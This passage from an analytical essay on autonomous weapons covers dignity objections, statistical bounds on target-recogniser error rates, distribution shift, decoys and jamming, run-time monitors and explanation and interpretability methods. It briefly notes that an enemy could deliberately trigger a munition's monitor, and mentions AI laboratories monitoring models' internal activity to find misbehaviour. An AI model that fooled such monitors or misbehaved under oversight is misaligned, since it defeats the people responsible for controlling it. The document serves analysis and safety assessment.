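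Sparrow's appeal to respect is more durable. He returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016). The head of Stop Killer Robots said in the joint statement of November 2026 that these weapons could undermine human dignity. Simpson and Müller trace the idea to Thomas Nagel, who argued that anything we intentionally do to other people, even in war, should be aimed at them as persons. A munition that matches a shape to a profile does not treat the people inside that shape as persons or as anything else. The objection applies even if the target is lawful and the weapon never makes a mistake.

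Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. People were reluctant to use self-checkout tills but got used to them, and few people now think artillery is a less respectful way to kill than a sword. The tills are a poor comparison, since people can get used to things that are wrong. Artillery is a better one, because a gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the individuals there. Anyone who objects to the munition on these grounds therefore has to object to much of modern warfare or explain why a machine's selection is worse.

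One possible explanation is that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, at least decided that the people at that place should die. Sparrow makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines, that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. A fully predictable weapon would meet this complaint, because the commander would be making that decision. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to select people by sensor readings, whoever launched it and however well they understood it. That objection is strongest against weapons that target people directly, and accurately explaining why a particular person matched the profile does not answer it.

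## Can a weapon's behaviour be predicted in a changing environment?

The ICRC and the defenders of tested reliability both want commanders to know what a weapon is likely to hit. They disagree about busy places, and much of the dispute concerns whether a weapon's error rate in one place is a good guide to its error rate in another. That is mostly a factual question, and there is some evidence on it, though far more from laboratories than from battlefields.

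### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers show the farmland munition's recogniser 3,000 civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a tank. Its true error rate is probably low but may not be zero. If it mistakes a fraction p of such vehicles for tanks, and the trials are independent, the probability of no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a mistake support an error rate of at most 0.001, or one vehicle in a thousand, with 95% confidence.

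This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be much lower. One mistake in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a thousand.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Three thousand frames of the same ten harvesters, filmed from a circling drone, are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten trials without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as about 26%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, warns of this problem in radar images, where pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates.

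The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 3,000 error-free trials in summer put no bound on the error rate in snow.

### An afternoon over the fields

Suppose the commander takes 0.001 as the munition's false-match rate, which is twenty times better than the one in fifty assumed earlier. Suppose also that the search area holds two civilian vehicles per square kilometre that look something like armour. Over 100 square kilometres there would be 200 such vehicles, and the expected number of false matches would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. When the expected number is m, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 − e^(−m), or 18% here.

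| Situation | Look-alike vehicles | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sq km, conditions as tested | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 sq km, conditions as tested | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 sq km, unfamiliar conditions | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 86% |
| 10 sq km, unfamiliar conditions | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |

The figures assume, not quite correctly, that the munition examines every vehicle once, that every vehicle is equally likely to cause a false match, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. A munition that finds a tank early will dive on it and never examine the remaining harvesters, so the table overstates the danger from a single munition when tanks are present. But a munition that circles for an hour examines the same harvester many times. If it examined each vehicle twenty times, with a separate one-in-a-thousand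 risk each time, the chance of a false match over the full area would be 98%. Results from successive looks at one harvester are closely related, so the real figure would lie between the table's figure and 98%.

Mistakes may also come in clusters. A recogniser might be almost perfect except on one day in a hundred, when low sun through dust makes it misjudge one vehicle in ten. Its long-run error rate would still be 0.001. The chance of at least one false match would be only about 1% on a day picked at random, but practically 100% on the bad day.

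By the same arithmetic, keeping the chance of a false match to 1% over the full area would require an error rate of about 0.00005, which would take 60,000 trials without an error to establish. An area of ten square kilometres would require only 6,000. The limits on area that the ICRC and Article 36 defend on legal grounds therefore also make the weapon easier to test.

A large campaign can cancel this benefit. Ukraine's Hornet drones are fairly similar to the munition in the example. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. If an army sent a hundred munitions, each to its own ten square kilometres of farmland, the expected number of false matches would be two,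 and the chance of at least one would be back to 86%.

### Unfamiliar ground, weather and angles

According to UNIDIR, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its makers used to develop and test it. Such data are hard to get in war. Dust may hide half of a vehicle, the enemy may field a new model, or a jammed receiver may report the wrong position. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) concludes that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. "Impossible to anticipate" seems too strong for many failures, since people can anticipate dust, though it is harder to anticipate how much it will affect the system.

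The table assumes a tenfold increase, which experiments suggest is not excessive. Shaya trained a neural network on radar images of forty models of civilian vehicle standing on sandstone and bare soil. It identified the right model in 96.8% of new images from those places, but in only 22.8% of images from a factory site, an urban area and woodland. Its error rate was about 24 times as high in the new settings.

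The network did badly in new places partly because it had learned to recognise the terrain around the vehicles. On an older set of images of ten military vehicle types, Shaya blanked out the middle of each picture, leaving only a thin frame of terrain, and a network still named the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the change-of-scene experiment, showing the network only a square around the vehicle raised its accuracy in new places from 22.8% to 30.8%, but most of the loss remained. A second network, which its makers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in new places and relied even more on the background in familiar ones.

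The angle of view mattered too. When Shaya tested networks at an angle 15 degrees steeper or shallower than any in their training, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at a gap of 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A munition that circles and then dives views its target from many angles in one flight. Uneven training made the problem worse. When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, the network usually misidentified those few as a type it had seen from that angle. An army with plenty of aerial footage of tanks and little of harvesters might therefore find that its recogniser mistakes harvesters for tanks, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

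A score close to 100% in familiar places did not predict the score in unfamiliar ones, and that finding carries over to weapons. The percentages themselves can't be taken as a weapon's false-match rates, because picking one model out of forty is much harder than telling a tank from a harvester, and a weapon's makers would train it on more varied scenes.

Results with ordinary cameras are less dramatic but not reassuring. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at European defence companies and research institutes, tests eight families of public object detectors on 80 videos of people and vehicles. Some videos were filmed in snowy Norway and others at a milder, rainier site in France. None of the detectors had been trained on military footage, and the videos were private,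 so the detectors could not have been trained on them. The best detector approached an average precision of 30%, on a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military recognisers still need military training data. Their test cannot show how often a detector would confuse a tank with a van, because they counted both as "vehicle".

More training and testing would help, but some false detections persist even after a great deal of both. Companies have run self-driving cars on public roads for years. Cummings (2026) reports that in half of these cars' crashes, another vehicle hits them from behind, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Many of these rear-end crashes may follow emergency braking for an obstacle that does not exist. Nobody knows what causes the false detections, though there is some evidence that shadows do,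 and low sun may contribute.

### Deception and jamming

The 3/n rule assumes that each vehicle is a random draw, but an enemy chooses what to put in front of the recogniser. If the recogniser mistakes one in a thousand arrangements of netting and scrap metal for a tank, random testing will seldom find that arrangement. An enemy who captures a munition can take the time to search for it, then place copies across the countryside, perhaps beside a village.

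People in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where Russia has tried out drones that select their own targets, have put plastic sheeting at various angles around the gas tanks at petrol stations to mislead the drones' cameras, according to Yeniçağ's Turkish report *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. It is not publicly known whether the sheeting works. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition software can recognise some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but needs constant updates as the other side changes its methods. An error rate against deception therefore depends on how skilfully the testers tried to deceive the weapon, and it goes out of date when the enemy finds a new method.

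Jamming can remove the limits on a weapon without affecting its recogniser. A commander who confines the munition to a strip of woodland two kilometres by five is relying on it to locate itself accurately. If jamming throws off its position estimate by up to a kilometre in any direction, the commander has to consider about 27 square kilometres instead of ten, and the extra ground may include the bus route. Jamming can also cut the video link an operator would have used to call off the strike. A time limit is more robust, because an onboard clock needs no signal.

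Armies give drones more autonomy partly because of jamming, so the problems of jamming and autonomy occur together. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

### Civilians on the move

A weapon can behave exactly as it did in tests and still become much more dangerous because people have moved. If families flee a nearby town by car, tractor and lorry, the number of look-alike vehicles might rise from two per square kilometre to twenty. The false-match rate stays at 0.001, but the expected number of false matches over the full area rises from 0.2 to two, just as it would if the false-match rate had risen tenfold. Correct matches also become more dangerous, because a tank that was alone on the road at noon may have a queue of cars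 behind it an hour later.

No test of the munition can reveal this, so the commander has to rely on recent observation of the area.

### Weapons that change after testing

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested, so if the munition's makers retrain its recogniser, the 3,000 clean trials no longer apply to it. The makers should run the new version on the old test images, but good results would be weaker evidence than before, because the makers have had the chance to tune the software to those images.

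Freezing a weapon's software is not a safe way to keep its behaviour predictable in a war where the enemy repaints its tanks every month. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers were training small models on small sets of images so that they could update the models quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armed forces built their procedures around hardware that stays much the same throughout its service life, whereas a software update could significantly change what a weapon can do within a week of its arrival. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, aims to test and monitor "weapon systems built to change over time" throughout their use.

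When a weapon is updated on a schedule, testers can examine each version before any commander launches it. They have no such chance when a weapon adjusts its own settings in flight. Two munitions from the same crate could also start to behave differently after a week over different fields, so testers would learn less about one by testing the other.

### When machines meet other machines

Two systems can each follow a simple, readable rule and together produce a result nobody expected. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the more expensive copy passed 23 million dollars before anyone stepped in. Testing either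 program against a fixed price would not have revealed the problem.

Autonomous weapons could affect each other by changing their surroundings. Suppose two munitions are searching the same wood and the first destroys a tank. Smoke drifts across the clearing, and a recovery vehicle and an ambulance drive up. The second munition's sensors now record a scene that testers never produced when they flew one munition at a time. An enemy's interceptor drones might also force the munition into steep turns, so that it views the scene from unusual angles.

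The number of combinations to test grows quickly as an army adds autonomous systems. With twenty kinds, it has 190 pairs to test, not counting larger groups or enemy systems. It can't test against the enemy's software because it doesn't have it. UNIDIR has warned that interactions between autonomous weapons and cyber operations can multiply complexity and create new vulnerabilities. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* describes a possible "flash crash", in which opposing swarms escalate a fight faster than people can follow.

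Little public evidence shows how likely any of this is. CSIS describes Ukrainian work on swarms as small-scale experiments, and no army appears to have published a trial in which independently built autonomous weapons opposed each other. The obvious precaution is to keep other autonomous systems out of the area, but a commander controls only the friendly ones.

### What trials and combat have shown

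Official tests of complex weapons often involve very few shots. The AARGM-ER is an American missile that homes on air-defence radars. FlightGlobal reports that it succeeded in one of three tests against simulated air defences in the 2025 fiscal year, and that range safety staff terminated one of the other two after its release. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The missile's range also exceeds what most test sites can handle, and DOT&E does not expect full operational testing until after the missile first enters service. These failures show that a weapon can be unreliable even when its target profile is simple. They are not evidence that the missile would choose the wrong target, since a radar's signal is a much narrower target profile than a picture of a tank.

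Ukraine has produced several widely quoted numbers, none of which is a false-match rate.

- Drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% without it, according to CSIS. The figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, and a "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable radius. They describe how well a drone reaches a target, usually one that a person has chosen.
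- In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the process automated, Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported. That percentage is a share of the work, not a success rate. The announcement described one success, and one success in a single attempt would rule out only success rates below 5%.
- Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones by their sound, has a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). It is a sensor, and a false alarm from it does not by itself kill anyone.

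The public evidence on weapons that choose their own targets consists of single events. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said in 2026 that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut, set to attack whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy told reporters that there was no video and no connection to the drones, and that "everything it sees will be killed" (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Without video, it is hard to see how anyone could have established what the other drones struck, or whether they encountered anything they should have left alone.

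The best-documented case is a small Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that its operators had sent it towards the station, where it was to select its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank. Investigators found no antenna on the drone, and its computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that listed its types of target. The drone never reached the tanks. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that it failed to get round a building beside the station.

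The drone hit a wall, and no one has reported that its recogniser mistook one object for another. A false-match rate from a test of the recogniser, however accurate, would not have covered this failure. People could have predicted the danger without knowing much about the software, because an explosive drone flying at a petrol station in a city is likely to kill people whether it works or not. Russia has published nothing about how many such drones it has launched or where the others went.

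This gap is partly due to the weapons' design, since a munition that destroys itself beyond radio contact leaves few records. Armies also have more reason to publish hits than misses. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified annual test reports from public view, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, since a list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails would be very useful to an enemy, but the removal means that outsiders must take more on trust. No false-match rate against civilian vehicles appears to be public for the Hornet.

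### Simulation, monitoring and proof

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more trials. A computer can generate harvesters in many colours and under many sun angles, much faster than a test range could. Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025) did something like this in *Multiple Distribution Shift*. They simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, trained a detector on each, and then tested it on mixtures of weather it had not seen.

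Three million simulated trials without an error would give a bound of one error in a million, but only for simulated harvesters. The simulator might leave out a real condition, such as wet straw on a roof, that affects one vehicle in a hundred and causes a recognition error in one of every ten such cases. That condition alone would add an error rate of 0.001, a thousand times the bound. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that faults are rare. DOT&E accepts that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing, and wants rigorous checks that simulations give credible results. A convincing check would be to use the simulator to predict the outcomes of live trials before testers run them.

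Another approach is run-time monitoring, in which a second program watches the camera images and stops the attack if they look too unlike the training images. If the monitor blocked nine in ten of the false matches that unfamiliar conditions cause, the chance of at least one false match over the full area would fall from 86% back to 18%. Holding fire is safe for the farmer, but some tanks would escape, and an enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could set it off deliberately to avoid attack.

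A monitor may not recognise unfamiliar conditions quickly enough. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measures how long detection methods take as well as whether they work. A warning that comes after fifty unusual images is useful to a mapping service, but it is too late for a munition already in its dive. The recogniser's own confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common family of methods for estimating a detector's accuracy from its outputs tends to overestimate it when conditions have changed.

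Some changes in a weapon's environment do not show up in its images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs, such as different brightness, from "concept shift", where the inputs stay the same but their correct label changes. If a bus carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, a monitor that compares images would not detect the change.

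In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the software has it for every possible input, which is a stronger guarantee than a statistical bound. This suits the simpler parts of a munition. Engineers could prove that the software never commands a dive after the time limit, or when the navigation unit reports a position outside the search area. The second proof would still be valid under jamming, but the munition could dive on the village if the reported position were wrong.

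Proof is much less useful for the recogniser. Engineers can sometimes prove that no small change to the pixels of a particular image would alter its label, but they cannot prove that the recogniser will never label a harvester as a target, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a harvester looks like from the air.

### What would settle it for a particular weapon

For some weapons the evidence may already be good enough. A gun that fires only at objects approaching a warship at missile speed, far from air routes, faces few kinds of object that could fool it, and testers can try most of them. The farmland munition is at the other extreme. To trust it there, a commander would want at least the following:

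- results for the exact software version in the munition, broken down by vehicle type, light, weather and angle of view
- enough independent trials on the civilian vehicles common in that area to support the error rate in the commander's calculation
- trials of the whole munition, including navigation and the final dive, with jamming switched on
- an attempt to deceive it by people with time, money and a captured copy
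- a record of every launch in earlier use, including the ones that went missing.

Even if the components scored well, the whole system would still need trials, because technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations, as CNAS (2025) notes.

Tests in places that the developers had never seen would be the most informative. The 3/n rule applies again, with places as the trials. Suppose testers take the munition to five new regions and show it 600 civilian vehicles in each, without a single false match. They have 3,000 clean trials with vehicles but only five with regions, and five clean regions are compatible with the munition failing badly in as many as 45% of similar regions. Lowering that figure to 5% would take about sixty clean regions. Few armies will test a munition in that many, but they can test it in the region and season in which they expect to fight.

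## What explanation methods reveal about a target recogniser

Few armies can test a munition in sixty regions, but testers could learn more from five if they knew what the recogniser was responding to. Error-free tests in five regions are decent evidence about a sixth if the recogniser's scores depend on turrets and gun barrels, which look much the same everywhere, but poor evidence if the scores depend on soil. Researchers have developed many methods for finding out what a recogniser responds to. Some work fairly well, but several popular ones have failed simple tests of whether they describe the recogniser at all.

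### A recogniser that has learned mud

Suppose most tanks in the training images stood on muddy tracks, and most civilian vehicles on tarmac or stubble. Mud would then help distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles, and training would strengthen any settings that respond to it. In a much simplified version, the recogniser adds points for the vehicle to points for the ground to get a tank score, and the munition attacks anything that scores above 4.

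| In view | Points for the vehicle | Points for the ground | Tank score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on a muddy track | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | Attack |
| Tank on a dry road | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | No attack |
| Harvester on a muddy track | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | Attack |
| Harvester on stubble | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | No attack |

If the test images came from the same collection as the training images, almost all of them would fall in the first and last rows, so the recogniser would look excellent.

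People have told a similar story about tanks for decades. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks, and it seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the weather and even whether the tanks were real. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody seems to have shown that it had. The researchers who were probably giving the talk had worked on a processing step that removes overall brightness, and the Army then classified their final reports.

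The wolf recogniser that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use as an illustration was real, but its makers trained it badly on purpose. They wanted to see whether people would spot the problem with the help of explanations, and almost all did.

Radar research has documented a shortcut that nobody planted. Shaya found that a network could usually identify a military vehicle from a thin frame of terrain. On the set of forty civilian models, a network that was never shown the vehicles still identified 63% of them, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Networks given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5% on the military set and 87% on the civilian one, so the vehicle is enough for a high score, but a network can also identify many vehicles without it.

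Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of cropped picture, so the results show that the background reveals which vehicle is in the picture, but not that a network trained on whole pictures uses it. Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues that tested this more directly. When they blanked out the terrain in pictures given to a network trained on whole ones, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle instead lowered it to 27%. Part of both drops may have occurred because the network was not trained on partly blank pictures.

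### From pixels to a score

A "convolutional" network, a common kind of image recogniser, works in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. One grid gives a high number wherever a dark edge lies above a light one, and another responds to a certain speckle. A typical network sets negative results to zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and after many layers some units respond to wheels, tracks or wet soil. The last layer multiplies these units' outputs by another set of weights to give a raw score for each label.

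Many recognisers then turn the raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the harvester on the muddy track scores 4.1 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "harvester", the percentages are 86, 10 and 4. They would be the same if all three scores were ten points lower, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. An object that hardly resembles anything on the list can therefore get 86% for "tank".

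People can find the reasons for a very small model's output by reading its weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each weight is how much its input counts. But Shaya's main network has about 50 million weights. A weight in the middle multiplies the output of a unit whose meaning depends on thousands of earlier weights, and later weights determine whether the product raises or lowers the tank score. The same weight also helps to score buses. So nobody can identify one weight as the reason for the attack on the harvester.

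### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the tank score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. For the harvester on the muddy track, the map should highlight the mud. But it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. If the mud has raised the score as far as it can, changing the mud slightly won't change the score, so the map won't highlight it.

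Other methods try to fix this or to produce a clearer picture:

- Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, fades in the real one and adds up the gradients along the way.
- Grad-CAM measures how the score depends on units in the last convolutional layer. Its maps are coarse, but those units respond to larger patterns than single pixels.
- Guided backpropagation computes gradients but throws away negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives sharp and attractive outlines.

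In a 2018 study that Shaya describes, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM heat maps to examine a radar network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on the surrounding terrain to recognise six of the ten vehicle types.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the recogniser, but people have to work out what in those parts mattered. A bright patch beside a tank could mean that the recogniser used mud, track marks or shadow. In radar images the shadow is a legitimate clue, since its shape comes from the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing got 77% accuracy from shadows alone. A recogniser that uses shadows might do well in a new region where one that uses soil would fail, yet their heat maps could look very similar.

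### Heat maps that ignore the recogniser

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a trained recogniser's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and drawing new maps at each stage. The random numbers wipe out what the network has learned, so a map that explained the network should change a great deal.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They still traced the small bird in one photograph, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. In the integrated gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative values soon lost any relation to the original, but the bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have missed the difference.

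In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The network memorised its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some methods still highlighted a handwritten digit as though the network had recognised it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing both checks.

These failures could hide the fault in the recogniser that has learned to detect mud instead of tanks. A tank has much sharper edges than the ground under it, so a map that mostly traces edges would outline the hull and gun. Testers would then wrongly conclude that the recogniser had learned what a tank looks like.

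Researchers have since repaired some methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same fault in layer-wise relevance propagation, and removes much of it by making the labels compete for each pixel. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the check itself, arguing that the choice of task can confound the result, and describes tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. A method that fails on photographs of birds may therefore not fail everywhere, but an army would want to see it succeed on vehicles before relying on it.

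Passing the check proves little, because a program that used the weights to generate meaningless speckle would also pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. Testers would learn more by planting a fault. For example, they could train a recogniser on pictures in which every tank stands on mud, confirm that it depends on the mud, and see which explanation methods highlight it. They could then compare each explanation with a known right answer, although natural faults are probably subtler than planted ones.

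### Changing the picture

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the image that would have changed the result. For the harvester, it might be the same picture with dry soil. If the tank score falls from 4.1 to 1.1, testers know that the mud caused the higher score.

It is hard to find a meaningful change. If a computer looks for the mathematically smallest one, it will often find a faint pattern across the whole image that no person would notice, and learning that this pattern would have saved the harvester helps nobody. Engineers can restrict the search to realistic changes, often with an image generator. But a generator that makes the soil look drier may also sharpen the outline of the wheels, making it unclear which change mattered.

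Testers can avoid some of this by driving the same harvester onto different ground, or by pasting its image there. Shaya cites a study in which accuracy on the military radar set fell to between 50% and 60% when researchers swapped the terrain around the vehicles. The same approach would suit infrared images, in which a recogniser might have learned to identify tanks by warm, churned-up earth, or by the heat of engines that are always running in trials. Testers would have to vary the time of day and whether the engine is running, as well as the soil.

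Such changes can reveal differences that ordinary test scores don't show. In Shaya's experiments, the radar-trained network that relied more on the background identified 99.1% of the military vehicles from whole pictures, the same as the other network. An army choosing between them on accuracy alone would not have known that one was better at using the terrain.

Concept tests start from an idea that people already have, such as "mud". In the best-known version, called TCAV, testers collect some pictures with mud and some without, and record how the units in one layer of the recogniser respond to each. They treat each picture's responses as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and find the direction that best separates the pictures with mud from those without. Then they calculate, for each of a set of tank pictures, whether moving its point slightly in that direction would raise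 the tank score. If it would for 95 of 100 pictures, and directions derived from random sets of pictures don't have a similarly consistent effect, mud probably contributes to the tank score.

Unlike a heat map, this gives an answer in words. But if the muddy pictures are also darker than the others, the direction may partly represent darkness. Testers can also try only the concepts they think of, and nobody would test for straw bales next to a caravan unless something had already drawn attention to them.

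### Models that people can read

Engineers can build a recogniser whose output breaks down into parts, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier called HiT that adds up contributions from separate patches of the image, much as the recogniser in the table adds points. Randomising HiT's weights substantially changed its maps of these contributions.

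With such a model, testers could see that the mud contributed 3.0 of the harvester's 4.1 points. The map would be faithful, because the score is the sum of the points on it. Testers still could not tell from the sum why a patch of mud received its points, because a learned network produces each contribution.

Another design first scores a list of named features, such as turret, gun barrel and caterpillar tracks, and works out the label only from those scores. An officer could read the list to see why the weapon chose a label, but a feature's name may not match what the recogniser learned to detect. If every caterpillar track in the training images was muddy, the "tracks" score may really measure mud, and the officer would read a false reason. Engineers would have to test each feature on unfamiliar terrain, just as they would test an opaque recogniser's labels.

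### What the American programme delivered

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Explainable AI, or XAI, from 2017 to 2021. It paid about a dozen teams to develop systems that gave users explanations of their behaviour. The intended users included analysts searching images and operators of autonomous machines. The teams worked on explanations for deep networks, on models designed to be easier to understand, and on ways to infer a simpler model from an opaque one's behaviour. They also ran many experiments with users.

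One of the methods it helped to fund, RISE, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the recogniser's score each time. It then brightens the areas that tend to be visible when the score is high. RISE needs no access to the weights, so an army could use it on a recogniser whose manufacturer keeps the code secret. But like Belloni's experiment, it shows the recogniser pictures unlike any in its training data.

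The programme produced a large body of research and a public collection of software tools. Its managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. There is still no agreed standard for how faithful an explanation must be before anyone relies on it in a weapon.

### Looking inside the network

Heat maps relate the image to the score but reveal little about what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the units inside a network do and how they combine into "circuits". In the recogniser that has learned to associate mud with tanks, they might find a unit that responds to wet soil and trace its connections to the tank score. If switching the unit off lowered the score for tanks on muddy tracks but not for tanks on dry roads, it would be part of the explanation for the recogniser's reliance on mud.

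Researchers have disagreed about whether networks contain such tidy units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers studying language models looked for one neuron per concept and gave up. From 2023 they had some success treating concepts as combinations of neurons. By 2025 teams were getting different maps of the same model, and features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague. Here too, randomisation showed that common summary scores for these features often cannot establish whether a tool has found something the network learned.

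In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on single neurons too early. A well-known image network from the 2010s had a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks it simply detects a V shape. With ordinary improvements to that network's design, and no change in its size or training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Smaller versions have coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds.

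This is encouraging for target recognisers, which are also image networks and are tiny compared with a leading language model. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its reception was mixed. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers it an important advance but thinks some of the excitement was excessive, and doubts that interpretability will be solved soon. Readable neurons would also not be enough to make a recogniser safe. The "wet soil" neuron is readable, but the danger comes from how much the tank score depends on it.

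Two large AI companies have meanwhile lowered their ambitions for understanding neural networks. In December 2025 Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why it misbehaved.

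One of Anthropic's newer tools translates a language model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, they checked their findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If a leading laboratory is this cautious about its own models, an army should be at least as cautious about a translation of its munition's internal activity.

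### Before, during and after an attack

Explanation methods are most useful before deployment, when testers can use an explanation to decide what to test next without having to believe it. If a heat map highlights the ground, they can move the harvester to dry soil and measure how the recogniser's output changes. Developers can also use explanations to change how they train a network. Shaya suggests pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds during training, or penalising the network for attending to anything outside the vehicle, but has not yet tested whether either method works when the scene changes.

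Some of these checks need the manufacturer's help. Shaya recommends that developers report how well a network does with only the background and with only the vehicle, which takes two extra training runs. An army cannot do these runs itself on a finished recogniser, but it could require the manufacturer to report the results as a condition of purchase.

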